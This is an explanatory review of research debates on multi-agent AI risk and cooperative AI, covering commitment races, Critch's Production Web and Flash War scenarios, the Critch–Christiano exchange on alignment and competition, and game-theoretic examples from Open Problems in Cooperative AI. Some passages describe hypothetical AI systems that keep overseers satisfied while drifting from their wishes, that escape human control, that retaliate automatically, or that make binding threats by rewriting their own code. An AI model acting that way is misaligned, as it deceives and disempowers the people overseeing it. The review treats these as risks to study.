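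Clifton calls this a commitment race and compares it to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each would gain by visibly throwing out the steering wheel. With his payoffs, each driver gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. In one equilibrium, each driver goes straight with probability one tenth, so they crash one time in a hundred. Transparency can help, because a country that watches its rival closely may discover a doomsday device before the rival finishes it, but it can also hurt, because a driver has more reason to throw out the wheel if the other driver can see it.

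Even with no secrets and no race, the two countries may have incompatible ideas of a fair bargain. Peace saves them 30 in total. A might want to share that saving equally, which gives A 60 and B 40, while B might want to share the territory equally, at 50 each. Either division is better than war for both countries, but if A refuses anything below 60 and B refuses anything below 50, they fight. Refusing can be reasonable, since a country that accepts anything slightly better than war will be offered no more than that. More intelligence would not determine which principle they should use. The countries could settle the matter in advance by treaty, or engineers could build compatible standards into the systems that negotiate.

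An assistant that served A faithfully could take part in any of these failures. The law already limits some of them; Clifton notes that it typically does not let people who make a threat arrange to go to prison if they fail to carry it out. An AI system that could bind itself by rewriting its own code would not need a court to enforce its threat, so lawmakers would have to understand the technology to keep this limit in place.

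### First reactions to ARCHES

Rohin Shah highlighted ARCHES in issue 103 of his *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research. He left the 29 research directions out of his summary, partly for length and partly because he thought the introduction and the scheme of delegation were more important for most readers. Critch and Krueger wanted people to assess when publicly available algorithms and hardware could combine into something dangerous, but a reader on the forum LessWrong wondered whether anyone could do this without already knowing how to build the dangerous system.

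*The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a response from October 2020, supports the distinction between safe systems and a safe world. For example, engineers might make every self-driving car safe, and humanity might still go extinct from unforeseen effects of many AI systems interacting. This shows that safe systems could still leave the world unsafe, but not how likely that is.

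### Critch's scores for ten research areas

*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, November 2020) scored ten fields that already had active researchers. The scores are out of ten, and Critch called them entirely subjective. He wrote that about half his motivation was concern that single/single alignment would not be enough to prevent risks on the scale of human extinction. "Helpfulness" is a field's likely contribution to preventing such risks, and "educational value" is what a researcher worried about them would learn by working in it. "Neglect" measures a lack of technical progress rather than a lack of attention, and its values for 2030 are forecasts.

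| Field | Humans/AI systems | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015, 2020, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to new conditions | Zero/single | 1 | 4 | 5, 3, 1 |
| Agent foundations | Zero/single | 3 | 8 | 9, 8, 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 | 6 | 5, 4, 0 |
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 4 | 5, 1, 0 |
| Minimising side effects | Single/single | 4 | 4 | 6, 5, 4 |
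| Human–robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 7 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 8, 6, 2 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 5 | 7, 3, 2 |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 7, 5, 4 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 3 | 8, 7, 5 |

The helpfulness scores tend to rise with the number of people involved, but interpretability, a single/single field that helps people understand how a model reaches its outputs, ties for the highest score. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several systems learn by trial and error in a shared environment, scores only 2. Critch thought the field's most useful projects would get separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, but he worried that even these might help machines cooperate with each other and exclude people.

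Preference learning, which teaches a system what people want, and robustness get the lowest scores. Companies already have strong reasons to fund both, and Critch expected that progress in robustness would mostly help them release products sooner.

Critch thought technical research could do most for humanity's survival by "anticipating, legitimizing and fulfilling governance demands". A governance demand is social or political pressure for AI to have, or avoid, some effect on society. Researchers anticipate a demand by working on methods to meet it before the pressure arrives. Companies can more easily dismiss a demand as unreasonable if the method is ten years away rather than one. Publishing a real solution, even a partial one, legitimises the demand because companies then find it harder to claim that nobody could meet it. Once the demand becomes a law or professional standard, companies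 can use the method to fulfil it. Critch warned researchers not to exaggerate their results, since that would make it harder for the public to tell which demands are feasible.

He gave computational social choice, which studies voting rules and other ways to combine many people's preferences, as an example of a field that would meet a future demand. He expected aligned AI to make the economy too fast and complicated for people to monitor, so that algorithms would have to hold other algorithms to account.

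ARCHES had been vague about how technical work could help institutions succeed, and the argument about demands describes one way. It applies only where the lack of a method holds back a rule. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, commented on Critch's post that this was often not the case. Medical companies must document every step of development and quality control, and a regulator can audit the records and keep a product off the market. Holtman argued that governments could apply the same rules to AI companies without any new technology.

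Holtman's objection is strong for rules about how companies work but weaker for rules about how systems behave, because an auditor can read a complete record of a model's training and still not know what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation.

Another commenter, Daniel Filan, pointed out that some governance demands are unjust or useless, such as regulations that favour established companies over new competitors. Critch agreed that researchers should legitimise only the demands that deserve it. Someone has to judge which demands do, so even a researcher who only builds methods makes a political choice when choosing what problem to work on.

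Shah argued that Critch's own reasoning supports some of the fields Critch scored lowest. Most demands will be for a loosely worded property, such as fairness. Engineers would have to work out which behaviour counts as fair, train a system to behave that way and keep it doing so under new conditions. The training is close to preference learning, and keeping the behaviour stable is robustness. Shah expected that within a decade such methods would ensure, for example, that language systems almost never deceive people into thinking they are human.

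### Christiano's case for ordinary institutions

In the comments on Critch's 2020 post, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for his work on intent alignment, described how he expected people to handle multi/multi problems by default. In his view, organisations can use aligned systems just as individuals can, so firms and governments would have AI working for them. Systems representing individuals could also deal with one another in markets and democracies. Christiano agreed that important problems would remain but wanted to know which of the biggest risks technical research could reduce.

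He recommended two other kinds of work. One was improving institutions directly, in anticipation of AI, which he thought would most likely not look like AI research. The other was making AI relatively better at the tasks that help guide society. He doubted that computer scientists were the best people for either. He called making AI better at such tasks one of the most important kinds of research besides alignment, so he did not quite hold that multi-principal problems need only governance. But he saw no special need for a technical theory of dealings among many parties.

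Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful assistant does not automatically make society more likely to survive. To fit into society, an AI system must also let outsiders see what it is doing and that it is beneficial and fair. Otherwise, people may fight over what it is doing or whom it favours. Critch wanted engineers to build in these features from the start, rather than hope that an aligned system would later realise that its users needed them.

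Critch and Christiano disagreed partly about how companies decide when to release a product. If a company releases a system as soon as it passes 99% of its tests, better robustness research leads to an earlier release but not a more reliable system. Critch thought companies behave roughly this way. Christiano thought they weigh reliability against speed and other qualities, in which case research that makes reliability easier to achieve leads to more reliable products. Records of release decisions could help show which view is more accurate, although Critch later noted that confidentiality agreements cover much of the relevant information.

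Shah thought the main disagreement was about the relative size of the risks. He had estimated a 10% chance that intent alignment would fail with existentially bad results if concern for the long-term future led nobody to work on the problem. He was much more optimistic than Critch that governance would be adequate without special effort.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, was not convinced by Critch's conclusion. She said the choice of research also depends on how difficult each problem is, how quickly people would solve it anyway, whether they can make progress on aligning AI with society before they can align one system with one user, and how bad life would be for everyone else if a small group controlled aligned AI. She asked for more detailed arguments on these points.

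### The Production Web

Critch and Krueger had only sketched how an economy of automated companies could become unstoppable. In March 2021, Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* told several stories of failure for which nobody in particular is responsible. The main one is the "Production Web".

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing companies turn it into software that helps managers. Managers find that the software can do almost all of their work.
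2. Companies that do not automate fall behind, so nearly all of them automate.
3. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade with each other, until together they can operate without any outside companies. Machines replace nearly all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
4. The companies sell people a wealth of cheap goods. Each one roughly maximises production, but its real objectives are the products of earlier training and nobody can read them.
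5. Banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the records they need for audits. Courts judge competition cases by whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are getting cheap goods.
6. People eventually realise that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then, the facilities are too well defended and too important to everyday life for anyone to stop them. The companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

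Critch then changes who does what. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate and keep up, and countries that loosen their regulations grow faster than those that do not. The ending is the same because whoever fills each role faces competitive pressure to produce more.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others continue and the person catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised him on the concept and comments online as tkgilbert, explains it through markets. To understand such a failure, Gilbert would look at monopolies, unions and regulation before the choices of any particular firm.

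In a faster story, the "Flash War", two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons and promise to retaliate with total destruction. One country's system malfunctions and reports an attack that has not happened. In one version the system retaliates automatically, in another a human team retaliates under standing orders, and in both everyone dies. More accurate detection would make the malfunction less likely, but Critch also blames the practice of deterring huge threats with huge threats.

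Critch gives two explanations for the Production Web and accepts both. One is that many agents each contributed to the disaster, so preventing it would mean giving them all strong preferences against human extinction. The other is that competition gradually removed people from control, so preventing it would mean reducing competitive pressure and introducing more cooperative ways for companies to interact. Critch calls this a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules that lead self-interested parties to good outcomes. He was concerned that social scientists were doing most of the work on such processes and their risks to humanity, while few technical researchers who worried about extinction were studying them.

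A later reviewer called the post one of the most important on the subject but questioned Critch's assumption that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. The reviewer argued that large companies can remain inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against automation, which would slow the Production Web and give people more time to notice it.

### Whether the companies' systems were aligned

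In the comments, Christiano asked why any company would maximise production if its systems were aligned with its shareholders. He argued that such a company would automate, trade and produce a great deal, but the proceeds would go to people, who could use them to stay alive. If drinking water ran short, its systems would work as hard to secure water as to build factories. An aligned AI chief executive that foresaw catastrophe would also explain the situation to its board. Kosoy likewise thought the story described systems that had failed to serve their own users.

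Critch responded with a more detailed scenario, in which each company's automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings make the company slower than its rivals, so the board asks for fewer. The chief executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer all the companies to slow down together, but they never agree to, partly because of competition law. The company drifts away from what people want even though the chief executive has followed its instructions throughout.

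Christiano did not consider such a system aligned. He saw it as a central example of the failure that alignment research aims to prevent, because it keeps the board satisfied from day to day while moving further from what the board really wants.

Critch and Christiano used the word "aligned" differently. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and warned against treating a nearly aligned system as perfectly aligned. If a system preserves 99.99% of what people want at each of a million steps, it preserves practically nothing by the end, since 0.9999 to the millionth power is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The calculation assumes that losses accumulate and nobody corrects them. Christiano expected an aligned assistant to notice the losses and report them in time to stop them from accumulating.

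Agreeing on a definition would not have ended the argument, because Critch and Christiano also disagreed about competition. Critch thought that companies with no aim except acquiring more resources would tend to beat companies that also cared about people. Christiano thought their advantage was tiny. He imagined an economy where one group saves 95% of its income and spends the rest on human needs, while everyone else saves 99%. He estimated that the group's share of the world would fall by only about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. In a simple model where wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, the share falls by about a third, which slightly strengthens his point.

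Critch thought that the parts of rival societies that ran production would cooperate closely with each other and overwhelm the societies they came from. Christiano asked for a concrete example. He argued that if American manufacturers freely shared their methods with Chinese ones, they would lose money and competition would eliminate them. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, and said he would try to clear up the confusion in a new post. He had not yet given a clear reason why machines from rival countries would cooperate better than the countries themselves.

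### Whether aligned assistants could do the research later

Kosoy also suggested that cooperation might need less separate research, because people with AI systems that do what they want could ask those systems to design cooperative ones. The systems would also have a reason to make themselves more cooperative if they thought there was even a small chance that others would do the same. She thought it plausible that solving single/single alignment would take care of cooperation, but said the question needed more research.

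Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, argued that a few governments could force companies to slow down. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion of a world economy of more than $130 trillion, and China produced over $14 trillion. If these governments' advisory systems were honest enough not to hide an approaching extinction, leaders would have every reason to bargain, just as they have so far managed to avoid nuclear war. Shulman thought that reasonably effective single/single alignment would remove most of the risk. He doubted that technical work on multi-agent learning would help much, because aligned systems could do that work once they were capable enough. He thought the more important coordination problems would arise earlier, among the people developing AI.

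Critch was less confident in governments. He gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity went extinct. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at no more than about 3%. These are personal estimates, but they show that he and Shulman disagreed about what would happen as well as what to study.

Another commenter adapted the Flash War to challenge Shulman. In this version, leaders see their systems perform well in many areas and wrongly assume that they are also good at military strategy. The systems make the same mistake and recommend threats that they sincerely believe are safe. War then breaks out too quickly for anyone to intervene. Shulman thought leaders were unlikely to irreversibly hand over such decisions to systems so bad at predicting the consequences. The commenter replied that leaders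 might need tests from earlier cooperation research to judge whether the systems were competent. If so, people would need those tests before they could safely delegate the research.

The Center on Long-Term Risk returned to the question in 2022 with *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a sequence of posts about artificial general intelligence (AGI) by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni. They accept that alignment would prevent many conflicts. For example, if a system learned from its training data to seek conflict when nobody wanted it to, that would be a failure of alignment, which better alignment research would address. They also accept that showing how AI systems could fight is not enough to justify separate research on conflict. If intent alignment would prevent every conflict that human overseers do not want, and nothing else could, researchers might as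 well work only on intent alignment.

They therefore examine why parties might fail to avoid a costly conflict. In its introduction to the sequence, the Center on Long-Term Risk says that credible commitments and disclosing private information could prevent some conflicts. It adds that parties may find it too risky to adopt cooperation technology while several of them are competing early in AI's development, and that some commitments and disclosures may be computationally too difficult. Commitments and disclosure cannot by themselves resolve other conflicts, which come from miscoordination or from preferences that favour conflict. The countries with different ideas of fairness are an example of miscoordination, since each already knows the other's demand.

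The final post, *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), considers cases in which faithful systems enter conflicts that their overseers do not want. Consulting the overseers may fail to prevent a catastrophic decision. Systems may also lack the abilities needed to cooperate, or misunderstand their overseers' preferences about cooperation. In the territorial dispute, for example, A's assistant might know that A wants as much land as possible but not that A would rather settle for 50 than risk a war. The post also considers cases in which work on conflict might help even though the systems are not aligned with anyone.

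It directly addresses why people should not delegate this research to AI. One reason for caution is timing, since an assistant can study commitment races for its principal only if it has not already entered one. Clifton asked in 2020 whether engineers would need to make some design choices early so that AI systems could later inspect each other's code. If so, an assistant that arrives after companies have made those choices may know what they should have done but be unable to change it. The argument for waiting is more persuasive for problems that people can fix later, such as a poor voting rule, than for threats and designs that become permanent.

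### Where another researcher would do most good

People who agree on these facts may still choose different priorities. Critch told Christiano that he was thinking of the next talented researcher to join the field, and was not asking Christiano to stop working on alignment. He expected companies to fund alignment anyway, so he thought the new researcher would do more good by working on bargaining and cooperation between companies or countries. He said he would change his mind if the largest companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies wanted.

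Christiano saw a tension between this advice and the Production Web story. In the story, rich companies try to make their systems serve them and fail despite their incentive to succeed, which seems to be a reason to send more researchers to help.

Sammy Martin, later one of Clifton's co-authors, had argued in a comment on Critch's 2020 post that people should not rely entirely on single/single alignment when the alternative was relatively neglected. Christiano replied that he did not want to rely on it entirely either. He was trying to understand why Critch thought work on many parties was so much more important even before accounting for neglect, a stronger claim that Martin's argument did not establish.

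Christiano and Critch both wanted people and institutions to coordinate better, but they disagreed about the role of computer science. Christiano thought that work on the problems of existing institutions was generally more valuable than multi-agent reinforcement learning or computational social choice. Critch pointed to blockchains, which are shared digital records that can carry out agreements automatically. He argued that this technical invention had already changed how people cooperate and that more inventions like it were worth looking for, though he did not claim that blockchains would save the world.

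*intent alignment should not be the goal for agi x risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further than Critch. It calls for research that would build society's ways of resolving conflict into AI systems. It warns that work on intent alignment at best diverts resources from this research, and at worst leads to intent-aligned AI arriving first and making the remaining work harder. Shah was more moderate when he discussed Critch's 2021 post in his newsletter. He guessed that, other things being equal, one more technical researcher would do more good by working on intent alignment. But he thought this difference was small compared with the effect of researchers working on whichever topic interested them more.

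## "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" and its technical definition of cooperation

In December 2020, a month after Critch scored his ten research areas, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed cooperation as a field of AI research in its own right. The paper set out what the field would study, which related work it would leave to others, and how it might do harm. Allan Dafoe was at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, for which he had written the 2018 governance agenda. His seven co-authors worked at DeepMind, an AI laboratory based in London, and one of them, Kate Larson, also worked at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Their first draft dates from August 2019, before ARCHES, which the final version cites in a footnote.

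They prepared the paper for a workshop on 12 December at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. The organisers included Dario Amodei, the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In *Cooperative AI*, Graepel, Amodei and colleagues (2020) invited papers on topics from multi-agent learning to markets, negotiation and institutions. The speakers included computer scientists, as well as Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and economics, and James Fearon, the political scientist whose explanations of war Clifton had used. GovAI, Dafoe's centre, says in its summary *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that the paper led to the creation of a $15 million research foundation.

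### A field defined by a problem

Dafoe and colleagues asked for a "technically precise, problem-defined scope" because they feared that "cooperative AI" would otherwise become hard to distinguish from terms such as "trustworthy AI" and "beneficial AI". They chose the problem of how to improve the joint welfare of people and machines. They write that this problem is relatively well defined once someone has specified the situation and the agents in it.

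The definition covers machine translation, auction design and driverless cars, and Dafoe and colleagues conceded that it might look too broad. They replied that a research field is a bet about which conversations will be productive, so listing its topics explains little about it, just as calling biology applied chemistry explains little about biology. They thought researchers in scattered areas lacked a common goal, a shared vocabulary and enough contact with the biologists, economists and political scientists who also study cooperation.

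Game theorists and multi-agent researchers had worked on these topics for decades, as Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge, but that does little to refute such a bet. However, the bet provides no test for whether a particular project belongs to the field. In *Cooperative AI: Three things that confused me as a beginner*, an employee of the new foundation lists six descriptions of cooperative AI collected while preparing for the job interview. All six are phrases from the paper by Dafoe and colleagues, and together they did not give the employee a clear idea of what cooperative AI was.

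Dafoe and colleagues class alignment as vertical coordination, because the human's wishes take priority over the machine's. Alignment falls largely outside cooperative AI, which takes the agents' basic preferences as given rather than trying to shape them. If alignment succeeds, the person's and the machine's preferences match, which is an extreme case of a cooperation problem. If it fails, people need ways to control the machine, and Dafoe and colleagues mostly leave those to others too. Their main focus is horizontal coordination among principals.

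Suppose Ana's digital assistant and Ben's are arranging a meeting. Making sure Ana's assistant knows she hates early mornings is a vertical problem. Once it knows, finding a time that also suits Ben, who hates late afternoons, is a horizontal problem. The assistants may have to bargain, and each has to judge whether the other is exaggerating. Dafoe and colleagues thought alignment researchers gave too little attention to bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment.

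The boundary with alignment is less clear in practice. Dafoe and colleagues include learning what other people want among the skills needed for cooperation, and much of the research they cite on it comes from alignment. Taking preferences as given also assumes that each principal has settled preferences, although Dafoe and colleagues accept that people may lack conscious access to their own. Theorists can hardly avoid this assumption, since they must fix the players' payoffs before analysing a game, but in politics people often change their minds about what they want while arguing over it.

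By drawing the line this way, Dafoe and colleagues agree with Critch that horizontal problems would remain even if every vertical problem were solved. They argue for starting early on the grounds that cooperation depends on vocabularies, protocols and precedents that are hard to change once people rely on them, so AI systems already in use might lock in poor ones. That would be a reason to reject Kosoy and Shulman's suggestion of leaving the research to future aligned assistants, but Dafoe and colleagues give it a single paragraph and no example of a technical standard that had this effect. Nor do they argue at length that institutions would fail to solve horizontal problems.

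### How often interests conflict completely

Dafoe and colleagues sort situations by how far the parties' interests agree. In a game of pure common interest, whatever helps one player helps the others. In a game of pure conflict, such as chess, whatever helps one player hurts the other, so cooperation is impossible. Games between these extremes have mixed motives. Many of AI's best-known successes, including those in chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, were in two-player games of pure conflict. These games are convenient for researchers because a player can compute a strategy that guarantees a minimum result however well the opponent plays.

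Dafoe and colleagues argue that pure conflict is rare. When there are three players, two can usually gain by joining forces against the third. Even with only two players, who each have two options and rank the four outcomes from best to worst, the players have some interest in common in the overwhelming majority of the 144 distinct games. But this count gives every possible game equal weight, and rivals in a lawsuit or an election may often face the few games of pure conflict. Dafoe and colleagues say only that they believe such situations are relatively rare in the real world.

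"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" also examines whether machine learning researchers leaned towards studying conflict. It uses keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort multi-agent papers roughly into those on common interest, mixed motives and conflict. It then calculates what share of the citations to multi-agent work in several fields went to each category. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, about 10 to 15% of those citations went to papers on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

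A difference this large could persist despite a good deal of random mislabelling, but a bias in the keywords would matter more. "Chess" picks out AI papers easily, but an economist can write about a two-candidate election or a struggle over a fixed prize without naming a board game, so the method may undercount conflict in economics. At least 85% of machine learning researchers' multi-agent citations went to something other than pure conflict, so the figures do not show that they ignored cooperation. Work on conflict can also be useful elsewhere. Poker researchers invented counterfactual regret minimisation, which others later used to improve performance in mixed-motive games. Dafoe and colleagues conclude only that reinforcement learning researchers had underexplored opportunities to study games in which cooperation is possible.

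### Understanding, communication and commitment

Most of the paper covers four capabilities that help parties cooperate: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Dafoe and colleagues use small games to show how each removes a different obstacle.

Understanding means adequately considering the consequences of one's actions, how others will behave, and the beliefs and preferences behind their behaviour. In the paper's example, two researchers, Row and Column, each choose to work on problem C or D. Row's payoff is listed first.

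| | Column chooses C | Column chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Row chooses D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Column does better by choosing C whatever Row does, getting 1 instead of 0 if Row chooses C and 0.5 instead of 0 if Row chooses D. Row mainly wants to work on the same problem as Column. If Row knows Column's payoffs, Row can predict that Column will choose C and choose C too, so each gets 1.

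Suppose instead that Row does not know Column's payoffs and thinks Column will choose C with probability *p*. Row then expects *p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) from C and 1 − *p* from D, so C is better only if *p* is greater than 1.1/2.1, or about 0.52. If Row thinks the chances are even, Row chooses D, Column chooses C, and Row gets 0 while Column gets 0.5. Both do worse than they would have if Row had known Column's payoffs, even though neither was hostile and the same outcome was best for both.

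Knowing the payoffs is not always enough for agents to cooperate. In the paper's version of the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 1 each if both hunt a stag. Hunting a stag alone yields -1.2, and hunting hares yields 0 whatever the other does. Even if both know these payoffs, they may still settle for hares because each is unsure what the other will do. If one says "stag" and the other believes it, both do best to hunt the stag. A hunter would gain nothing by lying, since hunting hares yields 0 either way.

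The speed of communication can matter as much as its honesty. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, diplomatic messages between Washington and Moscow could take more than 12 hours to process, which is why the two governments later installed a hotline. Dafoe and colleagues see a role for cryptography where parties need to share some information but not all of it. For example, it can let researchers study many people's medical records for one purpose without reading them.

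Talk is less useful in Chicken. A driver who hears "I am going straight" may pretend not to have heard, but does best to swerve if the other driver is visibly committed to going straight. In the paper's version, both drivers get 0 if they crash. If one swerves for a committed driver, the one who swerves gets 0.5 and the committed driver gets 1.5.

The Prisoner's Dilemma calls for a conditional commitment, like the one the two firms made by submitting matching programs. Conditional commitments are harder to construct than unconditional ones, and Dafoe and colleagues want AI researchers to develop formal languages for expressing them and ways to predict how others will respond. In their example from public life, which needed no new technology, several American states have agreed to give all their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have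 promised the same.

### Institutions as objects of AI research

Dafoe and colleagues use "institution" for any system of beliefs, norms or rules that shapes what people can do and the consequences of doing it. A convention, such as driving on the right, holds because nobody gains by breaking it alone. A norm adds informal rewards and punishments. Legal systems and other formal institutions also assign roles, powers and penalties. An institution can move from one form to another. For example, users of a file-sharing network may refuse to share with people who never share, and programmers may later build the same rule into the network by slowing those people's downloads.

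In game theory, an institution can help players settle on one of several equilibria, or it can change the game. Fearon conjectured that designing changes to the game is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem. The paper uses a Prisoner's Dilemma to show how much such a change can achieve. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1.5. Both players defect if they play only one round.

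Now suppose that after each round there is a probability δ that the same players meet again, and that each permanently stops cooperating once the other defects. A player who always cooperates expects 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 1.5 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating therefore yields at least as much as defecting if δ is at least one third. Institutions can make δ high enough by tying current dealings to future ones, and Dafoe and colleagues cite trade negotiations at the World Trade Organization as a way of linking games. Reputation systems on sites such as eBay have a similar effect between strangers, because later buyers can read earlier buyers' ratings of a seller even if the seller never meets the same buyer twice.

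Most of the research on norms that Dafoe and colleagues propose would result in a technical product. Engineers can build a norm into agents before release or study how norms emerge among agents that learn together. Dafoe and colleagues want algorithms that predict which norms will work best, and agents that can apply a familiar norm in new circumstances. They also want to know how mixed groups of people and machines create and enforce norms. They expect that scientists, policymakers and citizens will have to decide some questions, such as whether machines must declare that they are machines.

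"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" treats law mainly as a source of commitment. A central authority can supply and enforce a legal framework, so that two parties who distrust each other can sign a contract and accept punishment for breaking it. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that trusted hardware and "smart contracts", programs that carry out an agreement automatically, could let parties commit themselves without such an authority. This may work when a program can check everything that matters, such as whether a payment has arrived. A program cannot as easily judge whether a builder did a careful job, and contracts that depend on such questions still need a court or an arbitrator.

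The most mathematical work on institutions is in social choice theory and mechanism design, and both have produced discouraging theorems. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, in general, no voting rule can satisfy several reasonable requirements at once without making one voter a dictator. But there are exceptions when preferences have a helpful structure.

Dafoe and colleagues mention the problem of people misreporting their preferences, which an office thermostat can illustrate. Three workers want 18, 20 and 25 degrees, and each is less happy the further the room is from that temperature. If the thermostat uses the average of their requests, honest answers give 21, but the third worker can get exactly 25 by asking for 37. If it uses the median, honest answers give 20. The third worker then changes nothing by asking for 37, and can only make the room colder by asking for less than 20. The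 other two can't gain by lying either.

Dafoe and colleagues hope that machine learning will find good rules where no such proofs are available. People would state what an institution should achieve, and an AI system would work out the design. Researchers had already used deep learning to design auctions. The resulting designs might outperform anything people could invent, but be harder to understand and impossible to prove correct. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether people value democratic procedures for their results or for their simplicity and openness. They take the growing mistrust of elections in several countries as a sign that these qualities matter a good deal. If so, a voting system that scored well in simulations could still fail if the losers refused to accept the result because they could not understand how the system worked.

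In 2018, Dafoe made institutions part of governance and left technical questions to AI safety. In "Open Problems in Cooperative AI", he and his co-authors also treat institutions as a subject for AI research. The two positions are compatible if one sorts work by what it produces. The paper discusses how to design institutions far more than who has the authority to adopt them.

### The planner and the pandemic

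Dafoe and colleagues distinguish two perspectives on a cooperation problem. From the individual perspective, a researcher tries to help one party achieve its goals in a setting with other parties, usually by improving that party's understanding, communication or commitment. From the planner perspective, the researcher tries to improve some measure of welfare for a whole population, usually through policies and institutions. In road traffic, building a car that merges smoothly is a problem for the individual perspective. Problems for the planner perspective include working out the best congestion charge and designing a navigation app that shortens most journeys by spreading cars over different routes, while giving each driver a reason to follow its advice.

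The two perspectives depend on each other. A planner has to know what drivers want, and a good negotiator may see a change of rules that would help everyone. But the word "planner" can also obscure a political question, because a mathematical model takes the measure of welfare as given. In a real city, somebody has to decide whether a congestion charge should minimise total travel time or spare people who cannot afford to pay, and residents may dispute that person's right to decide.

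The same gap appears in the paper's largest example, pandemic preparation. Governments could gain a great deal by sharing data on diseases, developing vaccines and pooling supplies. To do so, they need to understand each other well enough to divide the costs fairly, report outbreaks honestly and keep promises to share supplies in a crisis. They also need global institutions, which Dafoe and colleagues say would have to deal with political realities, conflicts of interest and demands for legitimacy.

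"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" uses the pandemic example to show what is at stake. By its figures, COVID-19 had killed millions of people and done tens of trillions of dollars in damage. The paper says that such global problems would not be the field's immediate focus. The example therefore illustrates the value of better cooperation, but it isn't evidence that AI research can provide it. A government that hides an outbreak because it fears travel bans can already report it. It needs a reason to, such as a fund that compensates countries for early warnings, and other governments would have to pay into that fund.

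Shah was nonetheless most hopeful about AI that helps others, including people, to cooperate on problems such as climate change and nuclear war. In the *Alignment Newsletter*, he discussed a 2021 commentary in which Dafoe and colleagues presented the field to a wider audience. He agreed that AI systems with better cooperative skills might avoid bargaining failures and be easier to align, but he saw the most room for improvement in helping others cooperate. He was less sure about the commentary's proposal to use multi-agent reinforcement learning for cooperation between AI systems. He thought it might be better to train a large language model on text and then use human judgements to make it cooperative. Developers have since built most AI assistants in roughly this way, although cooperation with other systems was rarely the aim.

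### How to divide the gains

The definition of cooperative AI relies on "joint welfare", which Dafoe and colleagues clarify in a footnote. Parties cooperate when they choose actions that make them all better off than some alternative would have. This rules out the crash in Chicken, since both drivers prefer any other outcome, but it does not distinguish between the other outcomes. If both swerve, each gets 1. If one commits to going straight, that driver gets 1.5 and the other gets 0.5, so the total is still 2.

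*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), by Stastny, Lyzhov, Dafoe and colleagues, makes this difficulty precise. They point out that most experiments on mixed motives used games with a single cooperative outcome that everyone could recognise. They study bargaining problems, which have several good outcomes, with players preferring different ones. In their main example, two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert.

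| | Second player chooses Bach | Second player chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First player chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First player chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Someone who wants the largest total will choose Bach, which gives 5 instead of 4. Someone who cares most about the worse-off player will choose Stravinsky, which gives that player 2 instead of 1. A third standard, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the two payoffs. Each concert scores 4 by this standard, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, which scores 4.5. All three standards treat the players impartially, but each recommends a different choice. If two companies train their agents on different standards, the agents may go to different concerts and get nothing.

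An impartial standard can still rule out some outcomes. If two players could receive payoffs of either (15, 10) or (1, 11), the second player would prefer (1, 11), but no impartial standard would rank it higher.

Stastny and colleagues then tested learning algorithms in games like this. One algorithm trains an agent to cooperate by a chosen standard and to punish partners who depart from it. When two such agents have different standards, each may treat the other as a cheat. Agents cooperated significantly more when each could accept several standards and adapt to its partner. But a flexible agent is easier to exploit, because it will give in to a partner that accepts only its own favourite standard. Stastny and colleagues call this trade-off fundamental.

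### Who counts as a party

Dafoe and colleagues call improving joint welfare a well-defined problem for a given set of agents, but somebody has to choose the set. Suppose two petrol stations agree to raise their prices, so that each gains 10 and their customers together lose 25. If the agents are just the two stations, they have cooperated and their joint welfare has risen by 20, but if the customers are included, joint welfare has fallen by 5.

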